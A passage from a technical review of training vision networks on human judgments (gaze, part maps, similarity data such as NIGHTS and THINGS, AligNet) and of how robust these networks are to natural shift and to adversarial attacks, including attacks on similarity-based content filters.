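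The most useful result missing from the paper is accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation budget. For comparison, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured ResNet-50 accuracy at 4/255 as 0.0% after ordinary training and 35.0% after adversarial training. A score of 20% for a harmonized ResNet-50 would be an important result, while a score near zero would mean that its higher tolerance offers little protection at this budget. A gradient-free attack, or perturbations computed on a different network, would directly test whether gradient masking explains the higher tolerance.

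No later test of harmonized networks with AutoAttack seems to have been published. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a later workshop paper from the same laboratory, Feng, Linsley and colleagues again searched for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision. They found that harmonization and adversarial training both increase tolerance and alignment, but only harmonization preserves accuracy on ImageNet. These results are more favorable to adversarial training than those of the 2023 paper, and they leave accuracy on unmodified images as harmonization's main advantage.

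### Human-drawn part maps under AutoAttack

Researchers have run the stronger test on a related method. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined adversarial training with maps of object parts, such as an animal's head, body, feet and tail. Annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 100,000 ImageNet images, 100 per category. Where a reference database did not define an object's parts, volunteers said which ones mattered for recognising it. These maps cover the whole object and label each part, whereas importance maps grade locations by usefulness.

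Li and colleagues trained a separate network on the outlines and used it to label the parts in the remaining ImageNet training images. They then adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against ℓ_∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, with small extra layers that predicted the part map from the network's internal activations. These layers are used only during training, so the finished classifier is the usual size and has no unusual operations that might hinder an attack. The table shows accuracy on 10,000 validation images, measured under AutoAttack in every column except the first.

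| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ_∞, 4/255 | ℓ_∞, 8/255 | ℓ_1, 75 | ℓ_2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Adversarial, with part maps | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% | 6.2% | 24.3% |

The part maps helped in every column, and most against ℓ_2 perturbations, which neither network had seen in training. But the gain at the training budget is only one percentage point and is easily lost. Three variants that supervised fewer layers, or left out the connections between them, scored between 36.9% and 37.1% at 4/255, below adversarial training without part maps. With the hand-drawn maps but not the machine-made ones, accuracy fell to 33.0%, perhaps because the network overfitted to the annotated images. The harmonizer also has human maps for only a minority of its training images, though it uses them differently.

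Agreement with people improved by a similarly small amount. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is 0 if a network and a person make the same mistakes no more often than chance, and 1 if they always do. Human part maps raised it from 0.195 to 0.204 with ordinary training and from 0.252 to 0.261 with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone raised it from 0.195 to 0.252, about six times the gain from the part maps.

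### Gaze in the training loss and gaze in the input

The gaze-weighted adversarial training of Gong and colleagues changes the loss by changing the perturbations that the network trains on. With A for the experts' gaze map of a bird photograph, g for the input gradient of the loss, and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the perturbation is

δ = ε (max(A) − 2A) ⊙ g/‖g‖_2

If the largest value in A is 1, a pixel that no expert looked at gets a factor of +1, and its change raises the loss, as in ordinary adversarial training. A pixel with half the maximum attention does not change. The pixel with the most attention, often on the bird's head, gets a factor of −1, so its change lowers the loss and makes the image easier to classify.

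They trained EfficientNet-B0 in this way on 5,990 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and used ordinary ℓ_2 adversarial training, without gaze weights, as a control:

| ε | Overlap of top 5% of pixels, gaze-weighted | Overlap, unweighted | Accuracy, gaze-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 67.6% |
| 0.1 | 35.1% | 32.9% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 38.7% | 33.5% | 66.6% |
| 1.0 | 42.6% | 34.2% | 66.7% |
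| 5.0 | 50.6% | 31.8% | 65.0% |

The overlap rose clearly only with the gaze weights, so the gaze data caused the better match. Gong and colleagues did not attack the classifier's decisions, so it is unknown whether the gaze data also made it harder to fool. In the paper's attacks, they altered photographs from a ten-category subset of ImageNet to change a network's saliency map, then measured how much of the original map remained. The networks in that test were trained with other penalties and no gaze data.

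The master's thesis *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks by Integrating Human Viewing Strategies* (Velychko, 2025) changes the networks' input but not their loss. It uses eye-tracking recordings of people learning to classify Greebles, artificial objects they had never seen before. It trained networks on full images, enlarged patches, or patches surrounded by padding, which imitate the narrow field that a person sees sharply. It then tested them on six kinds of input, including patches chosen by human gaze and images overlaid with a gaze heatmap. Training on padded patches worked better than training on full images, and accuracy on patches stayed stable as the adversarial perturbations grew stronger.

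That stability is a reason for caution, because a large enough perturbation can turn any image into any other, so accuracy under a working attack must eventually fall. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues checked this on their own networks and found that accuracy dropped towards zero. A flat curve may mean that the perturbations remained small, or that the attack did not account for the cropping. If an attacker computes a perturbation for the full image but the network sees only a patch, much of the perturbation is lost, and the rest was not optimised for that patch. The gaze-guided inputs also need a person's fixations for each test image, so part of the benefit may come from a person locating the object at test time. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) avoids this requirement by taking fixation points from a computer model of human gaze.

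## Training on similarity judgments: agreement with people and natural-shift robustness

Besides importance maps, researchers have trained networks on judgments of similarity based on small distortions, visible differences such as pose and layout, and relations in meaning. A kind of judgment that helps a network on one task often harms it on another. The robustness results from this work concern natural shift.

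### Low-level judgments: LPIPS

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the perceptual metric that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the forced choices in BAPPS. It borrows a network that someone has trained for another purpose, such as classifying ImageNet photographs, and compares two patches as follows:

1. Run both patches through the network and record its responses at five layers.
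2. At each location in each layer, rescale the list of channel responses to a length of 1.
3. Subtract one patch's responses from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, and square the results.
4. Average over the locations in each layer, then add up the layers.

With f_l for the rescaled responses at layer l, N_l for the number of locations there and w_l for the channel weights, the distance is

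d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_locations ‖ w_l ⊙ (f_l(x) − f_l(x₀)) ‖²

In the basic version, training adjusts only the channel weights and leaves the pretrained network unchanged. For VGG16, there are 1,472 weights, one per channel. For each BAPPS trial, the training program computes the distance from the original patch to each distorted copy. A second, small network uses the two distances to predict the share of people who prefer each copy, and a cross-entropy loss penalises the difference from the actual share. A channel that responds strongly to changes people overlook ends up with a low weight.

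Zhang and colleagues found that distances between a pretrained network's features match human similarity choices much better than older formulas based on pixel differences, even before any fitting. Fitting weights to human choices improves the match a little further, but this changes only the distance measure, so the network still classifies images the same way.

### Mid-level judgments: DreamSim and tuning on NIGHTS

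Fu, Tamir and colleagues introduced DreamSim, a similarity metric for whole images, in 2023 together with the NIGHTS dataset. DreamSim joins the outputs of three networks into one feature vector and, unlike the basic version of LPIPS, also tunes the networks themselves to fit human similarity judgments. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks tuned this way also improve at tasks other than predicting similarity.

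They tuned five vision transformers, plus DreamSim's combination of three. DINO and DINOv2 had learned from photographs without labels, CLIP and OpenCLIP from photographs with text, and SynCLR from computer-generated images. In the formulas below, x is the reference picture of a NIGHTS triplet, and x₀ and x₁ are its two variations. The distance between two pictures depends on the angle between their feature vectors:

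d(x, x₀) = 1 − f(x)·f(x₀) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x₀)‖)

The training loss is a hinge loss with a margin m of 0.05:

L = max(0, m − ȳ·Δd), where Δd = d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)

Here ȳ is +1 if people chose x₁ as more similar to the reference and −1 if they chose x₀.

Suppose the reference has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with x₀ and 0.82 with x₁. The distances are 0.20 and 0.18, so Δd is 0.02. If people chose x₁, the network ranks the pictures correctly, but the difference is smaller than the 0.05 margin, so the loss is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. If people chose x₀, the loss is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Once the preferred picture is closer to the reference by at least 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer changes the network.

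To limit how far the networks could move, Sundaram and colleagues used low-rank updates. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts only a correction to it:

W′ = W + s·BA

where s is a constant, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a matrix of 768 by 768, a typical size in these networks, the correction has 24,576 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. Even so, a network can easily train for too long. In a test on finding matching clothes, accuracy rose quickly and then declined after about 1,000 updates, which is little more than one pass through the 13,900 training triplets, though it stayed above the untuned network's.

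### What NIGHTS tuning improved and what it harmed

The table shows the number of comparisons in which the tuned version of a network did better than the original. Each comparison uses one measure on one dataset for one network.

| Task | Networks | Better after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | All six | 35 of 36 |
| Finding the same garment in another photo | All six | 18 of 18 |
| Segmentation | DINO | 10 of 10 |
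| Segmentation | DINOv2 | 6 of 10 |
| Depth estimation | DINO | 17 of 18 |
| Depth estimation | DINOv2 | 10 of 18 |
| Classifying natural images | All six | 7 of 42 |

Segmentation assigns every pixel to an object or category, and depth estimation measures how far away each part of the scene is. Both need information about individual places in the image, while a NIGHTS judgment concerns the whole image. So for these tasks, Sundaram and colleagues applied the hinge loss to the network's summary of the image joined with the average of its patch features. They then froze the network and trained a single linear layer for each task.

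Tuning improved 16 of 20 segmentation results and 27 of 36 depth results. Nearly all of DINO's results improved, but only 16 of the stronger DINOv2's 28 did. The four segmentation results that got worse were all for DINOv2, on datasets that had contributed to its pretraining, so tuning may have undone some of what it had learned about them. These counts overstate the amount of independent evidence because they include several measures per dataset, which usually rise and fall together.

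The counting gains vary by dataset. The researchers estimated how many objects an image contains by finding the most similar training images and using their known counts. On computer-drawn scenes with a few simple objects, tuning reduced CLIP's average error from 1.09 to 0.81 objects. On CARPK, whose images contain far more objects, the error fell only from 52.5 to 52.3. The images in many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects, so training on the judgments probably made the networks more sensitive to small differences in number.

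The clothing task comes closest to a test of natural shift. The network has to match a customer's snapshot with a shop's photograph of the same item, despite changes in lighting, background and pose. The combined network ranked a correct match first for 23.4% of snapshots after tuning, compared with 13.5% before. Tuned networks were also better at choosing examples for OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model that classified each new image after seeing the three most similar labelled images. This held even for medical scans and scenes from a 3D game environment, which look very different from NIGHTS images.

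Accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs fell in 35 of 42 comparisons across seven standard datasets, and OpenCLIP lost accuracy on all seven, by as much as 6.7 percentage points. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on the judgments makes models represent pictures that look alike but belong to different categories more similarly, which makes it harder to tell similar breeds or flowers apart. The use of generated images in NIGHTS is a less likely cause, because SynCLR was originally trained on generated images and its accuracy mostly fell too.

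### Comparing the judgments as training data

To test whether any set of triplets would work as well as NIGHTS, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with the same number of triplets from BAPPS, from THINGS, and from ImageNet labels (two images of one category and one of another). Only NIGHTS clearly improved counting and clothing retrieval. BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets had little effect, and THINGS made results worse. NIGHTS also did best on segmentation and depth. On classification, all four sets generally lowered DINO's accuracy, and BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets often lowered it less than NIGHTS did.

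The researchers' explanation is that BAPPS distortions are too superficial and THINGS relations too abstract for these tasks, while NIGHTS varies properties the tasks depend on, such as pose, colour and number. That fits the pattern, but the datasets also differ in label quality. Every NIGHTS label is unanimous, whereas a typical THINGS label is one person's answer. The settings also came from earlier work on NIGHTS. A fairer test of THINGS would average out disagreement between people and choose settings for that dataset, as later work on conceptual similarity did.

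Similarity judgments can also be used before the main training. *Beginning with You* (2025) presents Perceptual-Initialization, which first trains only the image encoder of a CLIP model on NIGHTS, for 32 passes with a similar hinge loss, and then proceeds to the usual training on images and text. The paper reports that this order improves representations and alignment. It avoids overwriting a finished network, but the much longer training that follows can erase what the model learned from the judgments.

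### Conceptual judgments: transforming a finished network

The simplest way to use judgments of meaning is to leave the network alone and reweight its output. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, modelled the similarity of images i and j as

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

where f_ik is the value of feature k for image i, and chose the weights w_k that best reproduced people's similarity ratings. This can stretch or shrink each feature, but it can't combine features into new ones.

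Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used a full matrix W, which can also combine features, and fitted it to odd-one-out answers from THINGS. With x_i for the network's features of image i, a later version of the formula defines similarity as

S_ij = (Wx_i + b)·(Wx_j + b)

For a triplet i, j, k, the probability that a and b are the most similar pair is a softmax over the three similarities:

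p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

If the similarities are 2 for the aeroplane and the elephant, 1 for the aeroplane and the football, and 0 for the elephant and the football, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a person picks the football as the odd one out, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. Fitting W lowers the average loss over all answers. A matrix fitted to THINGS also improved the match with two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so the improvement was not limited to the odd-one-out task.

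Closer agreement did not make the features more useful, however. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, compared a "naive" transform, which only discourages large values in W, with one they called gLocal, for global and local. The gLocal transform minimises

(1 − α)·L_global + α·L_local + λ ‖W − w̄I‖²

L_global is the odd-one-out loss above, and w̄ is the average of the diagonal entries of W. If W equals w̄I and b is zero, the transform just rescales all the features equally, so the last term pulls the solution towards the original arrangement. L_local protects each image's neighbourhood. For every ImageNet image i, a softmax over its similarities to all other images gives a distribution that puts most weight on its nearest neighbours. With P for this distribution before the transform and Q for the one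 after it,

L_local = −(1/(m² − m)) Σ_{i≠j} P_ij log Q_ij

where m is the number of images. The term is smallest when every image keeps the neighbours it had.

The table gives results for a large CLIP network. Few-shot accuracy is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on five labelled examples per category. Anomaly detection, scored by AUC, is the task of spotting images that do not belong to a given category.

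| Transform | Agreement with people on THINGS | Few-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.71% | 67.71% | 90.16% |
| Naive | 60.13% | 47.62% | 92.79% |
| gLocal | 60.05% | 69.91% | 95.19% |

The naive and gLocal transforms agree with people equally well, but their few-shot accuracy differs by 22 percentage points because the naive transform changes far more of the local neighbourhoods. Only 12.2% of ImageNet images kept the same nearest neighbour after the naive transform, compared with 76.3% after gLocal. The THINGS answers contain a lot of information about broad distinctions, such as animals versus vehicles, but almost none about fine ones, such as one dog breed versus another. A transform fitted only to those answers can therefore distort the fine distinctions.

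The gains from gLocal were largest when the training and test images came from different subtypes of the same broad category. On one such test, Entity-13, the few-shot accuracy of the same network rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels improved on such tests but hardly at all on others. The researchers suspect that these networks' features don't capture the concepts people use, in which case no matrix could recover them.

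### AligNet: from human answers to ten million triplets

AligNet, which appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, gets around this limit by retraining the whole network. It comes from the same project as the Levels dataset. Retraining needs far more triplets than THINGS can safely supply, because its answers concern only 1,854 photographs. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned networks directly on those answers, accuracy on ImageNet from one example per category nearly always fell below that of the original network. They therefore used the human answers to build a teacher, and the teacher to label new triplets:

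1. **Estimate how divided people are.** A statistical model called VICE pools all the THINGS answers, estimates each object's position along a set of dimensions together with its uncertainty, and from these produces a probability p* for each of the three possible pairs.
2. **Fit the teacher.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, which learned from images and text much as CLIP did. Its own parameters stay fixed. Training finds a matrix W and an offset b that minimise

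   (1/n) Σ_s KL(p*_s ‖ q_s) + λ ‖W − w̄I‖²

   where q_s contains the teacher's probabilities for triplet s.
3. **Choose new triplets.** The fitted teacher processes the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, and a clustering algorithm groups them by similarity. Each new triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another. Muttenthaler and colleagues made ten million of these.
4. **Label them.** A softmax over the teacher's three similarities gives a soft label, meaning a probability for each pair and not just a winner.
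5. **Train the student.** The network to be improved learns to reproduce the soft labels while staying close to its pretrained parameters θ*:

   (1/B) Σ_s KL(teacher_s ‖ student_s) + λ ‖θ* − θ‖²

   where B is the number of triplets in a batch.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the teacher's soft label for the three pairs is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a student that gives each pair one-third has a divergence of 0.30, and one that gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.03. A student that put all its probability on the first pair would name the right odd one out, but its divergence would be infinite because it would give zero probability to the pairs that some people choose.

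The student learns about human judgments only through W and b, roughly 1.3 million parameters fitted to 4.7 million human answers. It never trains on the answers themselves. Fitting W and b raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the noise ceiling of 66.7%.

Retraining with AligNet helped most when a linear transform alone left accuracy low. For a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, accuracy on THINGS was 34.9% at first, 45.5% with only a linear transform and 60.5% with AligNet. For CapPa, which learned by writing captions for a very large image collection, the linear transform alone reached 61.0% and AligNet 62.1%. Networks like CapPa already seem to contain most of the distinctions people make, in a form that a linear transform can extract.

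The choice of triplets also mattered. Students trained on random triplets were consistently worse at learning from one example. Triplets built from ImageNet's category labels worked as well as those built from clusters, provided the fitted teacher labelled them.

### Agreement with people after AligNet

The table shows how often each network picks the same odd one out as the majority of people in the Levels dataset, before and after AligNet.

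| Network | Coarse triplets | Fine triplets | Class-boundary triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| CapPa | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
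| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Before AligNet training, the two classifiers trained on ImageNet labels were barely better than guessing on coarse triplets. Afterwards, all the networks scored between 66% and 69%, above the human figure of 62%. For example, an ordinary ViT-B places lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and AligNet moves lizards towards other animals.

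A network can score above people because it can learn the typical answer, while people with unusual opinions lower the human score. AligNet trains networks to give the typical answer, since its soft labels come from a model of thousands of people's answers. The high scores don't mean that the networks perceive the images in a more human way than people do.

Most networks improved on fine triplets, even though the THINGS answers contain almost no comparisons within a category. DINOv1 did not improve, and no network reached the human figure. How well THINGS covers a category seems to matter. On an older set of similarity ratings, AligNet improved the match with people for animals and vehicles but not for fruit, vegetables or furniture, which Muttenthaler and colleagues think are rarer in THINGS.

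The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. For each triplet, the researchers compared how evenly a network spread its probabilities with how long people took to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation was between about 0 and 0.18 before AligNet and about 0.5 afterwards. Training did not use response times, so this is good evidence that the soft labels captured real uncertainty.

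Agreement with people at one level of similarity carried over only weakly to another. On the small distorted patches of BAPPS, AligNet changed accuracy by less than two percentage points for every network, usually increasing it. AligNet also gives each image a fixed position regardless of context. Born and colleagues added their context-dependent similarity to networks already trained with AligNet, which further improved the match with human choices.

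### Learning from one example and from unfamiliar subtypes

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the networks on tasks with correct answers. They froze four networks and, for each of ten datasets, trained a linear classifier on each network's features with one labelled example per category. AligNet raised accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. DINOv2 gained the most, on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where its accuracy rose to 2.7 times its former level. Larger networks benefited more. With ten examples per category, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. Part of the improvement comes from copying a strong teacher and would occur without the human data.

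The BREEDS benchmarks test robustness to natural shift by grouping ImageNet categories into broad classes and splitting the members of each class between training and testing. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every network on all four BREEDS benchmarks, and the weakest networks gained most. Even SigLIP-So400m, the network the teacher was based on, improved when trained as a student.

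This is the most consistent result in the study, but BREEDS is also the test most similar to the training. AligNet training pulls members of the same broad group together, which directly helps on BREEDS. A randomly initialized ViT-B trained only on AligNet triplets matched the pretrained networks on two of the four benchmarks. But the same network reached about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, where fine distinctions matter, compared with 56% for a pretrained SigLIP of equal size.

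AligNet training also exposed the students to the held-out subtypes. It draws its triplets from the whole ImageNet training set, which includes poodles and German shepherds, and its soft labels place these breeds near other dogs. Pretraining on ImageNet had already exposed some networks to such images, so comparing those networks before and after AligNet is fair. For the others, some of the gain could come from the extra exposure.

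### ImageNet-A and other difficult photographs

ImageNet-A is further from the training objective, because networks must identify the exact category of photographs that fooled an earlier network. AligNet raised accuracy on ImageNet-A for every network in Muttenthaler and colleagues' main results. The largest gain, 9.5 percentage points for CapPa, was a 1.6-fold improvement, which implies a rise from roughly 16% to 25%. The average gain was 5.6 points, larger than on any other ImageNet variant they tried. The average gains were 1.8 points on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and similar corruptions, and 1.4 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The SigLIP networks became slightly worse on both. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, AligNet made little difference on these ImageNet variants or even lowered accuracy.

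ImageNet-A contains only unmodified photographs, so gains on it are not evidence of attack robustness. The AligNet paper reports no tests with optimised perturbations in its main results or supplement. Muttenthaler and colleagues mean natural-shift robustness when they write that alignment improves robustness.

The supplement compares AligNet with adversarial training, but only on images without adversarial perturbations. The accuracies below are for networks of the same size (ViT-B), and those for networks without AligNet come from another group's survey.

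| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7% | 11.3% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial | 73.4% | 8.8% | 50.7% |
| CLIP | 68.4% | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Ordinary, then AligNet | 77.6% | 15.2% | 40.2% |
| SigLIP, then AligNet | 82.8% | 37.0% | 81.4% |

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that AligNet is on average about as good as adversarial training on such tests. The comparison is rough, because the survey's networks and scoring may differ from theirs. On ImageNet-C, it gives 34.3% for ordinary training and 72.3% for ordinary training followed by AligNet. That gap is far more than AligNet is likely to explain, since its average gain on ImageNet-C was 1.8 points. Differences in networks or scoring may also affect the results on the other test sets.

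The benefit of human judgments looks modest, even if the figures are only roughly comparable. On ImageNet-A, AligNet raised an ordinary ViT-B to 15.2%, while CLIP reached 50.0% without any similarity judgments, by learning from a much larger and more varied collection of images and text.

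## Attack tests of models trained on human judgments

Fitting a perceptual metric to human judgments makes its choices more like people's on unmodified images, but this agreement may not hold when someone deliberately alters an image. Some people have a motive to do so, because similarity metrics can help trace copies of a picture or filter out prohibited ones, and a small perturbation might get a picture past the check.

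### Reversing a metric's choice

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked several metrics on triplets from NIGHTS and BAPPS. For a reference image r and two candidates x₁ and x₂, a metric computes two similarities and picks the candidate with the higher one. The similarities therefore work like the logits of a classifier with two categories, and the attacker can use the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

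maximise L([sim(r + δ, x₁), sim(r + δ, x₂)], y) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here y is the candidate that people chose. The attacker changes only the reference, which affects both similarities. This resembles a realistic case in which someone alters a picture before a filter compares it with stored pictures.

Suppose the reference has a similarity of 0.85 to the candidate people chose and 0.80 to the other. This gap equals the 0.05 margin in DreamSim's training, so training no longer widens it. A perturbation that lowers the first similarity to 0.82 and raises the second to 0.83 would reverse the model's choice.

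Croce and colleagues ran 100 steps of the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, with a budget of either 4/255 in the ℓ_∞ norm or 3 in the ℓ_2 norm. The images had 224 by 224 pixels, so an ℓ_2 budget of 3, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about two steps out of 255. Besides CLIP and DreamSim, they tested two earlier metrics designed to resist attack, and two of their own:

- *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS. It adjusts only the channel weights and leaves the underlying network, AlexNet, unchanged.
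- LipSim copies DreamSim's distances into a network that limits how far any pixel change can move the features. Two further variants also trained on NIGHTS directly.
- Robust CLIP is a CLIP image encoder after adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255. The supervised version trains on category names. The unsupervised version keeps the features of a perturbed image close to the original encoder's features φ_orig of the clean image, by minimising the largest value of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖² within the budget.

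The table shows how often each metric made the same choice as people on NIGHTS.

| Metric | Human judgments in training | Unmodified images | ℓ_∞, 4/255 | ℓ_2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, tuned | NIGHTS | 95.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | NIGHTS | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | BAPPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, pretrained | NIGHTS, through DreamSim | 86.6% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
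| LipSim, margin 0.5 | NIGHTS | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP, unsupervised | None | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| Robust CLIP, supervised | None | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |

Training on the human similarity judgments in NIGHTS raised CLIP's agreement with people by 8.2 percentage points but did not make it more robust. Supervised adversarial training, which used no similarity judgments, raised agreement by 5.1 points, and the model kept 81.9% accuracy under the ℓ_∞ attack. For every architecture in the study, the robust versions of CLIP and DINO agreed with people better than the originals did.

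Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, and that the features that remain relate more to what an image shows. But the benefit seems limited to judgments of appearance. On the odd-one-out questions of THINGS, CLIP scored 50.7%, its unsupervised robust version 51.2% and its supervised robust version 48.1%. Both robust versions were less accurate than CLIP at naming ImageNet categories (62.6% and 67.1%, compared with 71.8%).

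Further checks support the robust scores. For the unsupervised model, raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 left ℓ_∞ accuracy at 74.3% and lowered ℓ_2 accuracy by only half a point. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no additional failures, so gradient masking is unlikely. The small distortions in BAPPS were much harder, and under the ℓ_∞ attack the supervised model fell from 74.1% to 26.8% and DreamSim to 0.0%.

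### What the constraint in LipSim guarantees

*LipSim* uses a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning that changing the pixels by an ℓ_2 distance of ε moves the features by at most ε. The network then projects the features into a ball of radius 1. If similarity is the dot product of two feature vectors, the gap between the two similarities is

f(r)·(f(x₁) − f(x₂))

Changing r by ε shifts this gap by at most ε‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖, so no attack within the budget can reverse the choice if the original gap is larger than that.

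The guarantee can certify triplets only for attack budgets below 1, because f(r) has a length of at most 1 and the gap is therefore never larger than ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖. The drop to 26.5% came from an attack with a budget of 3, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee.

In such a network, a larger margin on human judgments means that an attack must change the pixels more to flip a judgment. An ordinary network can reach the same margin by stretching or reshaping its features while remaining extremely sensitive to small pixel changes. This probably explains why tuning LipSim on NIGHTS with a margin of 0.5 raised its accuracy under the ℓ_2 attack from 26.5% to 53.1%, while tuning CLIP on NIGHTS left its accuracy at zero. The comparison doesn't show that the judgments had to come from people, since a larger margin might also help with triplets labeled in other ways.

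R-LPIPS reweights AlexNet's channels, which can reduce the influence of a fragile channel but cannot change what the channel responds to. Even on BAPPS, the kind of data it was fitted to, its accuracy fell from 72.8% to 7.0% under the ℓ_∞ attack.

### Robustness first, human judgments second

Croce and colleagues also tuned their robust encoders on NIGHTS, using low-rank updates and only unmodified images. One might expect this to undo some of the adversarial training. Instead, accuracy under attack on NIGHTS rose for all seven encoders they tuned, in both norms. These are the results for three of them:

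| Robust encoder | Unmodified images | ℓ_∞, 4/255 | ℓ_2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unsupervised | 90.6% → 95.3% | 74.3% → 85.6% | 66.1% → 81.6% |
| CLIP, supervised | 92.3% → 95.0% | 81.9% → 87.2% | 78.5% → 84.5% |
| DINO, unsupervised | 90.9% → 95.0% | 72.2% → 78.2% | 73.2% → 79.2% |

Better accuracy on unmodified images explains only part of the gain. For the unsupervised CLIP encoder, the ℓ_∞ attack left 82% of the originally correct choices unchanged before tuning and 90% afterwards.

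The researchers conjecture that NIGHTS is an easy task that needs only a few features. After adversarial training, the features it needs are already robust, and tuning reduces the weight of the remaining non-robust ones. A second explanation is that tuning widens the gap between the two similarities, so the attacker must close a larger gap even if the features are as sensitive as before.

Another of their experiments fits both explanations. They froze the encoder and trained only a small network on top of it, which raised the ℓ_∞ accuracy of the unsupervised CLIP model from 74.3% to 78.2%. Since the encoder's features did not change, the improvement must have come from using them differently. Updating the encoder as well raised the accuracy to 85.6%.

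These results favour adversarial training followed by light tuning on human judgments for a model that needs both robustness and agreement with people. An ordinary encoder has no robustness for tuning on NIGHTS to preserve. However, Croce and colleagues did not test the opposite order. Their unsupervised method could be applied that way, with a NIGHTS-tuned encoder as φ_orig, and might preserve much of the agreement with people. LipSim comes closest to that order because it starts from DreamSim's tuned distances, but its architecture is too different for a fair comparison.

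### From choosing similar images to classifying them

A metric can also classify an image by copying the label of the most similar image in a labelled collection. Croce and colleagues used this method to detect pictures of guns among ImageNet photographs and to detect pornography. The attacker tried to get a prohibited picture classified as harmless by moving its features towards those of 16 harmless images outside the labelled collection, with an ℓ_∞ budget of 8/255.

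The table shows the share of prohibited pictures that each detector recognised. All the encoders are versions of the same CLIP network.

| Encoder | Guns, unmodified | Guns, attacked | Pornography, unmodified | Pornography, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.1% | 9.9% | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| CLIP, then NIGHTS | 98.2% | 20.4% | 76.2% | 6.5% |
| Robust CLIP, unsupervised | 98.0% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 75.0% |
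| Robust CLIP, unsupervised, then NIGHTS | 97.0% | 68.4% | 85.0% | 78.8% |
| Robust CLIP, supervised | 97.6% | 87.4% | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| Robust CLIP, supervised, then NIGHTS | 98.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 65.6% |

Here, tuning a robust encoder on NIGHTS lowered accuracy under attack in three of four cases, by as much as 24 percentage points, so the robustness gained on NIGHTS triplets doesn't reliably carry over to other tasks. This would be expected if tuning concentrates the encoder on the few features needed for NIGHTS, which may not be the ones that distinguish a rifle from a car wheel. The tuned unsupervised encoder also raised more false alarms, recognising 68.0% of the harmless ImageNet pictures, down from 85.8% before tuning.

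Tuning ordinary CLIP on NIGHTS doubled its score on attacked pictures of guns, to 20.4%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker neither knew the labelled collection nor targeted the detector's decision directly. A stronger attack could well remove the gain.

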